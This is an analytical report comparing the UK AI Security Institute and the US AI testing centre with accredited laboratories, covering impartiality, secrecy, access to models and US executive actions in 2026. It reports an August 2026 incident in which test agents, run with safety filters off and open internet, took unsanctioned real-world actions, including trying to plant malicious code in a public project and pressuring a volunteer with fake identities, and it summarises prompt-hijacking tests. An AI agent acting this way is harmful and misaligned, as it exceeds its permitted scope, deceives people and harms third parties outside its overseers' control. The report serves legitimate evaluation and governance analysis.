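Other accreditation bodies have nonetheless accepted such structures. ILAC's list of signatories shows NVLAP as a member of the recognition arrangement for testing and calibration since November 2000. Bolivia's accreditation body, a directorate of the country's metrology institute, joined in July 2024, when the 2017 edition was already in force.

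NVLAP's safeguards are fairly concrete. A federal regulation gives its chief the authority to make accreditation decisions, which the chief can delegate only within NVLAP. Fees support the programme, so it depends less on NIST's budget, but they come from the laboratories it assesses. NVLAP is weakest on the requirement for different top management, because its chief reports through NIST's hierarchy to NIST's director, who also oversees the services from which NVLAP is supposed to be separate. NVLAP says the managers above its chief have no direct involvement in accreditation.

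The US AI testing centre was a component of NIST in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). By November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) described it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The difference hardly matters on NVLAP's reading of the rule, since the centre is a linked body either way. Moving it out of NIST would not end AI testing at NIST, which also has a newer programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that grades models' performance in selected areas. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported the programme's launch in July.

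The centre can therefore test models while NVLAP accredits laboratories in other fields. Problems would arise if NVLAP also accredited AI evaluators. Leaman and Hackett explain that NVLAP sets up new programmes in response to requests and demonstrated need, and does not decide their scope alone. An AI programme would need assessors who understand AI tests. NVLAP routinely uses NIST staff as assessors, so the centre would be an obvious place to look. But the centre's staff might then assess organisations that work with the centre or compete with it for access to models. NVLAP could exclude them, as it does the staff of the Office of Weights and Measures, but it would then have to find the expertise elsewhere.

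The centre could also apply for accreditation itself. The rule doesn't prevent NVLAP from accrediting another federal laboratory, but a European official might give little weight to one part of the Commerce Department vouching for another. ANAB and A2LA, which are private and also belong to the recognition arrangement for testing, would be more convincing. The British institute would have less of a problem because UKAS is a company outside the civil service. Its memorandum of understanding is with the business and trade secretary, whereas UK AISI belongs to the science department.

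### How measurement institutes check one another

National measurement institutes maintain their countries' most accurate standards for quantities such as mass, time and temperature. The laboratory that tested the kettle would have had its thermometer calibrated against a more accurate one, which had itself been calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a national institute. Nobody in the country has a more accurate thermometer to check the institute's against, so measurement institutes check one another.

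They do this under the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, named after the International Committee for Weights and Measures. The directors of 38 national institutes signed it in Paris on 14 October 1999. NIST signed for the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) for the UK. The institutes made the arrangement among themselves, so it doesn't bind their governments as a treaty would.

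Each institute publishes claims about what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. An institute might claim that it can calibrate thermometers between 0 and 100 °C to within 0.002 °C (an invented figure). Experts from its own region review the claim, and experts from other regions can also examine it. Approved claims go into a public database run by BIPM.

The institute also needs a quality system that meets ISO/IEC 17025. It can obtain accreditation, or it can declare its own compliance and submit to review by its peers. Some institutes choose accreditation. BIPM calls them "the special case of accredited national metrology laboratories", and the two systems issued a joint communication about them in 2020. NPL, one of these institutes, holds UKAS accreditation for many of its calibrations and belongs to the same British department as UK AISI.

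The most distinctive part of the arrangement is the key comparison, in which institutes measure the same object and publish how far they disagree. One institute coordinates the comparison and sends the object, such as a thermometer, from country to country. Each participant reports its measurement and uncertainty without knowing what the others found. If a result looks anomalous, the coordinator asks that participant to check for numerical errors, but does not reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy. If the participant finds no error, the result normally stands.

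The participants then agree on a reference value, often an average that gives more weight to the more precise measurements. For each institute, the report gives the deviation

$d = x - x_{\text{ref}}$

where $x$ is the institute's result and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference value, together with an uncertainty $U(d)$, usually at a 95% level of confidence. Suppose the reference value is 48.000 °C and an institute reports 48.008 °C, so that $d$ is 0.008 °C. If $U(d)$ is 0.012 °C, the result is consistent with the reference value. If $U(d)$ is only 0.004 °C, the deviation is twice as large as the uncertainty can explain. The institute probably has an error it doesn't know about and must find it, or else revise or withdraw the capability claims it affects.

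Key comparison results appear under the institutes' names, whereas proficiency tests usually identify laboratories by code. This makes leniency among peers harder to hide than in an ordinary review. A key comparison can still miss an error that all participants share, because the reference value would contain it too.

### How far the likeness goes

AI institutes have much in common with measurement institutes. They are few and mostly public, and it is hard to name a better-qualified laboratory that could check them. Some AI institutes have already run joint tests. The measurement institutes show that state laboratories can win recognition abroad without an accreditation body above them, as long as they publish their claims and compare their results.

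NIST wants to build a similar foundation for AI. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, its consortium of companies, universities and other organisations grew to about 280 members and is now meant to help develop a measurement science for AI. FedScoop also found that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments since founding it in 2024. That makes it hard to judge how far the science has come.

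There is no international unit for a model's skill at hacking, as there is for temperature, but ISO/IEC 17025 allows for measurements that cannot be traced to international units. A laboratory can instead use a specified method or consensus standard, provided that the method is clearly described, accepted as fit for its purpose and supported by suitable comparisons. AI institutes would still need to agree on such methods.

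Access is a bigger obstacle. A measurement institute can send its thermometer to any participant, but a frontier model usually belongs to a company that can change it, withdraw it or refuse to share it. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before the model's release. If so, the British and American institutes could not have compared results for it during that period. Even if all the institutes had access, they would need to confirm that they were testing the same version with the same safeguards.

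Averaging can also mislead, because a weak tester will tend to underestimate what a model can do. Errors in temperature measurement can go either way, so a weighted average is often a sensible reference value there. Suppose five institutes try to get a model to complete a simulated attack and only one succeeds. If its result is sound, the model can complete the attack, and the four failures mostly reflect the testers' skill. A key comparison for AI would need to give proper weight to the best credible attempt, or weak institutes could score well by agreeing with each other.

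### The features that would matter to an assessor

An accreditation assessor would want to know who directs a state AI institute. A government can decide which models its laboratory tests, just as a food agency decides which foods to sample. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements with developers that the centre renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. This alone need not affect any result, but if an official could alter a finding, the laboratory would fail the impartiality requirement. Informal lines of authority, like the one to the White House that AP reported in November, make this harder to check because the standard relies on the laboratory to define its own structure.

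Conflicting missions are a more ordinary problem. The centre's agreements are also meant to drive voluntary product improvements and inform the government about "the state of international AI competition". An institute that helps a developer fix a safeguard and then tests the fix is partly assessing its own work. An institute that compares domestic models with foreign ones may face pressure to rank the domestic ones higher. Separate staff and reporting could reduce both risks, much as they do at NVLAP, and an assessor could check whether the separation was real.

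Secrecy is a harder obstacle to accreditation. ISO/IEC standards require an accredited laboratory to give its accreditation body access to staff, premises and records, and to let assessors watch its work. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings. ANAB might find assessors with security clearance, but foreign peer evaluators also need to see how ANAB conducts its assessments, and they would probably not be admitted. The centre could seek accreditation for its unclassified tests only. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This would not in itself breach ISO/IEC 17025, because a laboratory may report to its customer alone, but a foreign authority cannot recognise a report it cannot read.

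An institute could obtain accreditation for a well-defined test even though there is no published requirement for AI models, but the lack of one limits what the institute could claim. When a customer wants a verdict such as "pass", ISO/IEC 17025 also requires the laboratory and its customer to have a clearly defined specification and a rule for deciding borderline results. Until someone writes these for a frontier model, even an accredited institute would have no agreed basis for certifying that the model was safe enough to release.

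## How does the UK AI Security Institute compare with an accredited laboratory?

UK AISI follows many of the practices that ISO/IEC 17025 requires, but it isn't accredited, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its own account of them. It also has no legal right to access the models it tests, and its tests are designed to find dangers rather than to show that a model meets a requirement.

### Legal position, money and access

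No Act of Parliament gives the institute any powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set it up as a research body that would not regulate anyone or be responsible for decisions to release a model. It stayed in that department until July 2026, when the government decided to break the department up. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the civil service's own use of AI, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The AI Security Institute's website still listed the old department in November.

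The government funds the institute and gives it priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. Developers therefore cannot punish an unwelcome result by cutting a fee, but they can refuse access to their next model because the institute tests under voluntary agreements.

In September 2026 the US government put pressure on these agreements. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's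 Mythos 5.1 but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But Narayan admitted that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

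### What the new name changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said in the same release that its work "won't change".

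The change was real but smaller than the new name suggests. The founding paper had listed bias and discrimination among the things to test, alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. The AI Security Institute has kept some of its work on social effects and still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, described the defence partnership as a turn towards military and national security uses.

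A narrower mandate is not a serious obstacle to recognition abroad, since every accredited laboratory has a limited scope. A foreign equality regulator would need to find another assessor. The same release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the British economy, which is more awkward because it made the government a partner of a company whose models its own institute tests.

### The institute against the standard

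The table compares the institute with ISO/IEC 17025, using public evidence, much of which comes from the institute itself. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it took its current name, explains how it designs and checks its tests. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes an evaluation that went wrong. "Met" therefore means only that the public evidence suggests the institute meets the requirement. An assessor would ask for records and watch the work. The last row is the check that accreditation adds to the standard, not a clause of the standard itself.

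| Requirement | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Partly met | Public money pays for the institute, but it needs developers' goodwill and has close ties to the government's AI strategy |
| Confidentiality | Partly met | Staff work with named access lists and code names; what developers learn before findings go to allied governments is unclear |
| Suitable, validated methods | Partly met | Staff review and approve tests in advance, but have not shown that all of them predict real harm |
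| Measurement uncertainty | Partly met | The institute names its main source of error but has no general way to put a figure on it |
| Reporting | Not publicly known | Developers get results before release; outsiders see only what the institute publishes |
| Complaints | Not publicly known | Its account of its testing describes no procedure for disputing a result |
| Control of test facilities | Not met in July 2026 | Agents acted on the live internet for up to three days before staff noticed |
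| Handling of faulty work | Met in the one known case | Staff stopped the tests, looked for causes and began checking earlier evaluations |
| Outside assessment | Not met | No accreditation body has assessed its tests of frontier models |

An assessor checking impartiality would probably start with the institute's leaders. De Zoete used to advise the prime minister on AI. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer at the same time. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she left both posts at the end of September 2026 to become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the unit that drives the government's AI strategy. Such ties are hard to avoid because most of the expertise is in a few companies, and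 a private evaluator would have similar ones. The assessor would want to see how the institute handles these ties, for example through written rules on who may take part in decisions about a former employer's model.

The institute looks stronger on confidentiality. It divides staff into groups that see only what they need, gives each main AI company and each pre-release test a code name, and has specialists try to break into its systems. But the standard also requires legally enforceable commitments, and little is public about the institute's agreements with developers except that they are voluntary.

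ISO/IEC 17025 does not require methods to be public. A laboratory can use a method it developed itself if it validates the method, which means showing with evidence that the method suits its purpose. The institute does some of this well. It writes, reviews and approves its tests, and drafts the report, before it receives the model. Staff tune their approach on one set of tasks and test the model on another, and they compare automatic graders' scores with those of human experts.

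The AI Security Institute acknowledges, though, that its validation is incomplete. It warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. Its three tiers of testing range from automated tests that take a few days to expert work that can take several weeks, and it does not know how well results from the quickest tier predict results from the slowest. The advance approval also leaves out the final prompts and settings, because staff adjust these to each model once they have it, so a second laboratory could follow the approved protocol and still get a different score.

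This affects the uncertainty of the results. The laboratory testing the kettle can report that the handle reached 48 °C, give or take a degree. The institute can report that a model solved a task, but a more skilled tester might have got the model to do more, and the institute concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the limit of what a model can do. Its result is like a laboratory report that the handle reached at least 48 °C, with no upper limit. Where uncertainty cannot be strictly calculated, ISO/IEC 17025 allows an estimate based on experience with the method. The institute could, for instance, report how much scores rose each time its staff spent another week on a model.

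The complaints row should not count against the institute. The standard requires a laboratory to have a complaints procedure and to describe it to interested parties on request, so a laboratory that publishes nothing about complaints may still comply, and somebody would have to ask it to find out.

### The disclosure of August 2026

The incident gives outsiders an unusual view of how the institute runs its test facilities. In late July its staff gave AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, and ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the most that the models could do, the staff gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

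Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. The AI Security Institute found no real-world harm. It stressed that the agents had not broken out of their test environment, since staff had deliberately left the route to the internet open.

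Several of the causes were ordinary laboratory faults. The institute used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in this one. Nobody was watching the runs live. The first actions date from 25 July, and staff noticed only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Errors in the task instructions also led agents to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within its limits. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

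The incident also raises a question about the measurements. Of the 10 runs that went out of bounds, nine involved Mythos 5, or about one in five of the 43 runs it took part in. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent of each other. A success rate that treats them as independent could mislead.

The response was much closer to what an assessor would hope for. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert and told GitHub, the platform that hosts the software project, before publishing. They began adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a proper solution, and started searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. ISO/IEC 17025 requires similar steps when work goes wrong, including checking whether earlier results are affected. The institute also planned an independent review by METR,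 an American non-profit that tests AI models.

Accreditation might not have prevented the incident. Assessors sample a laboratory's work every year or two, and the whole field seems to have underestimated the risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic reported comparable failures in their own testing. An assessor might still have asked why one evaluation lacked controls that all the others had. Accreditation would have made more difference afterwards, because the accreditation body would have set a deadline for the repairs, checked them and been able to suspend the laboratory. METR can publish criticism but has no such power, and it was still working out the scope of its review with the institute when the institute disclosed the incident.

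### Looking for danger and showing conformity

The deepest mismatch is in what the tests are meant to establish, and better monitoring and published uncertainties would not resolve it. A conformity report states whether a product such as a kettle meets a requirement published in advance. The AI Security Institute looks for dangerous capabilities, and its founding paper ruled out designating any system "safe". The institute explained in *Early lessons* that this is because the science is "too nascent" for its evaluations to work as certification.

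Reporting measurements without a pass-or-fail verdict does not rule out accreditation, but it can make a report harder for a foreign regulator to use. The regulator can compare a kettle's measured temperature of 48 °C with its own limit, but it usually has no such limit for a model's skill at hacking.

The institute has worked on narrowing this gap. It wanted to define capability thresholds, which are abilities that indicate severe risk and should trigger some action, and to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing them. A published threshold of this kind would work rather like a product requirement, except that a result below it wouldn't show that the model is safe, even though a result above it would show that the model is dangerous.

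### What the institute withholds

The institute gives several reasons for keeping its methods and some results private. A full account of how staff drew harmful abilities out of a model would help people who want to do the same. Unreleased models contain trade secrets. The tests could also lose their value, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, deliberately or by accident, so the institute asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. It also wants to work out how much it must share for others to trust its results without revealing its full method.

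These are good reasons, and accreditation can accommodate them because assessors see a laboratory's private methods in confidence. Without accreditation or anything similar, a foreign authority has only the published summary. Whether that is enough depends on the finding and the decision it has to support.

If the institute reports that a model completed a simulated attack on a company network, a Danish authority deciding whether to warn hospitals can reasonably rely on the report. One sound success is enough to show that the model can carry out such an attack, and an unnecessary warning would do little harm. If the institute instead reports that its staff could not get past another model's safeguards, and the same authority is deciding whether to let hospitals use that model, the authority would need to know who attacked the safeguards, for how long, with what methods and on which version.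 The institute has reason to withhold most of these details.

Some authorities can learn more than the public. The institute briefs allied governments, and its founding paper committed it to sharing test outcomes with countries where a model will be used, when it can do so safely. Others can use the institute's Inspect software to run their own tasks on released models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already do. That lets them check the tool, but not the unpublished tests or the skill of the people who ran them, so a country that isn't an ally has to rely on the institute's reputation.

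### The case for the present design

The voluntary arrangement has given the institute access that a regulator might struggle to get. Developers have let it switch off their filters, and it asks them for versions of models without safety training and for technical discussions with the people who know a model best. Those discussions might well become guarded if the institute could also block a release or impose a fine. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a parliamentary exchange in which a minister called the institute one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, as Narayan told Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

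The Institute also has the advantage of speed. A developer may be days from a release, and a test that first needed an accreditation body's approval could come too late to be useful. Accreditation bodies can reduce this delay by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory modify methods within agreed limits, but they would first have to agree on those limits for AI.

The founding paper also argues that only governments can run tests bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon, a tester may need information that no government will give to a private laboratory. The institute can compare a model's answers with classified facts, which makes its judgement better informed but harder for other countries to check.

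These advantages are substantial, but they depend on the goodwill of developers and, as has been clear since September, of the US government. The White House made its request even though developers trusted the institute.

### Would a legal duty to test change anything abroad?

Ministers have considered AI legislation for years. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Kyle once told technology companies to expect an AI bill that would make the institute an arm's-length body, separate from its department. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that another minister, Feryal Clark, promised AI legislation when asked about mandatory testing in July 2025.

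A year later the government had still not ruled out legislation. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of its approach, and pointed out that the institute already received models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. He said this before the trouble over access. After the summer's incidents he told Reuters that he would look at regulation if it helped, but warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*.

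In his speech of 12 October he went a little further, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" and announcing plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, so that serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. None of this would force a developer to submit a model. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Her institute had called in July for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

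A bill supported in Parliament by the MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of AI systems able to override human authorities and let the state monitor work leading up to them, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no power to compel access and that only legislation could change this.

A legal duty would help with impartiality, since a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. It would also make access more reliable, though not certain. The main developers are American, and Britain could enforce the duty mainly by keeping untested models off its market. If the US government barred a company from exporting a model, as it temporarily did with Mythos 5 in June, British law could not make the company send it.

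The duty would not by itself make the results easier to recognise. A law could require every developer to submit its models without stating what result is good enough, and foreign authorities would then receive more reports like the current ones. Parliament would also have to define what the institute tests. As eWeek notes, a duty could cover the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and network access, and their capabilities can differ greatly. An accreditation body would need the same definition before it could write a scope.

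If Parliament set a pass mark, the British test would become a conformity assessment, and other countries could compare the mark with their own. If the TBT Agreement also applied to AI models, Article 6 would oblige Britain to accept equivalent foreign results whenever possible. A developer might then present an American or European report and ask to skip the British test.

British law cannot oblige a foreign authority to trust the institute, and compulsory access to models would not show that its tests are good. The bill that Kyle once described might help recognition more than a duty to submit models alone, because an arm's-length institute could more easily show that ministers do not shape its findings. Someone outside the government would still need to examine its work.

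## How does the US centre compare with an accredited laboratory, and what changed in 2026?

The US centre's published reports on Chinese models come fairly close to what an accredited laboratory would produce, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests. In June 2026, a presidential order put the main decisions into a classified process, and officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders can therefore check very little of what the government has found out about American models since then. The centre must also defend American technology against foreign regulation, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality.

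### The mandate

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and at first worked much like Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British institute lists both evaluations on its website.

The institute stayed inside NIST when it became CAISI in June 2025. NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems. The mandate also gave it two tasks that have little to do with testing. It was to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and work with a NIST laboratory to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards" (quoted in ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

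Suppose CAISI found that an American model helped people attack hospital networks, and the European Commission used that finding to order the developer to fix the model. If the US government considered the order burdensome, CAISI would have to oppose it, and its staff would know this when they wrote their report. To meet ISO/IEC 17025, CAISI would have to show how it reduces the risk that this knowledge influences its reports, for example by having people with no say over test reports oppose such orders. CAISI does not mention any such separation in its description of itself.

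The centre has kept both tasks since it was renamed CAISSI following the order of 29 September 2026, which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Its mandate on NIST's website also includes evaluating "U.S. and adversary SI systems" and looking for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, so it classes some developers as adversaries before anyone has tested their models.

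### Testing a rival's products

The centre's evaluations of Chinese models are a good place to look for bias, because the US government is assessing products that compete with American ones. The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, with "Shortcomings and Risks" in the headline, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It published two more in July, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Chinese developers release such models with open weights, which means anyone can download and run them.

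CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its method in enough detail to judge it, including steps that a tester who wanted the model to look bad could have skipped. Staff downloaded the model and ran it on the centre's own servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. For the mathematics tests they used a prompt written by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

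The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | Available to outsiders? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | Yes | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
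| ExploitBench | Attacking a browser component | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

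$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are then $e^{\theta - \delta}$. Staff look for the values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. The centre scales its charts so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91% of the time.

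The formula treats capability as a single quantity. If a model is very good at mathematics and poor at repairing software, its overall score depends on how many tasks of each kind the centre included. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber skills, which reduces the problem there. It also publishes standard errors, but these don't measure how much higher a model could have scored with a better tester. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and computing budgets.

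### Did GLM-5.2 get a fair test?

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI disagreed, because the model had scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that the centre wrote itself, presumably PortBench. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on the private PortBench. The centre explains the wider gap by saying that no model could have seen its own benchmark's problems in training. This is plausible, but PortBench also tests rewriting programs rather than repairing them, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at that. Neither Z.ai nor a foreign authority can check which explanation is right, but an accreditation assessor could have examined PortBench in confidence.

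In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters, while the Chinese models ran without any added filters, as they would on a user's own servers. The comparison is fair for a company that plans to download GLM-5.2. It is less informative about Z.ai's online service, which the centre did not test and where results may differ, according to the report.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack. However, it refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It also resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in emails or documents to make an AI agent work for the attacker. The centre published these favourable results along with the unfavourable ones, which is some evidence against crude bias. But it also gave Z.ai's revenue and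 stock market value, which readers would not expect in a product test report.

The Kimi K3 assessment had a further safeguard because the British institute took part. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes noted that the simulated network had no active defenders. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their usual tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber skill is based on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench.

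British involvement makes it harder for the US centre to slant a result, but the institutes published only joint results. A key comparison would have shown how far their separate results differed, and might have explained a small discrepancy. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report and 24% in the report on Kimi K3, which does not explain the difference. Chance could account for some of it, but a foreign regulator would want to know whether the test setup had changed.

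These results have political uses. In a June 2026 letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and said its research helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They found in their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". On that view, a good test result would not help a Chinese developer much. The models' origin would be decisive, much as ownership is under the Federal Communications Commission's rule on test laboratories.

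### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defence department, decides the threshold after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

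Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. A covered model is one that the government considers very capable, and it hasn't necessarily failed any test. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. That release may come well before the public one.

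The final clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not restrict powers under other laws, such as export controls, which the government used ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the arrangement could fall short if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model.

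Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing, according to people familiar with the plans, and the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the details. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. So a foreign authority that hears nothing about a model can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold, the developer never submitted it, or the government withheld the result.

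### The halt to publication

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

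On 26 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and testers. The new arrangement was unclear. In his letter, Budd read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text seems to let the director decide only which models are covered.

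The halt was partial. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" and that Congress had started asking about the missing reports in August. This overstates the halt even in the autumn, when NIST announced guidance from CAISSI on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

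Both model assessments known to have been published after the instruction are of Chinese models. Officials may have stopped only the reports on American models, or they may have ordered a general pause and made exceptions. Both assessments include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, 57.2%, but doesn't show how well that model's safeguards worked, because the centre left it out of the safeguard tests.

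Publishing selectively can mislead even if every report is accurate. A buyer who reads the centre's reports learns in detail how people could misuse GLM-5.2, and much less about the weaknesses of competing American models. A foreign authority should therefore not take the lack of a critical report on an American model as evidence that the model is safe.

### Who runs the centre?

The centre had no permanent director for most of 2026. The Associated Press reports that one director was hired in April and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still acting head when the Associated Press published its report on 8 November. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which leaves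 little money to keep its testers separate from the staff who promote American technology.

The reports about White House control rest on unnamed sources. On 12 October CNA carried a report from The Information that three senior officials at the centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official had told The Information of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

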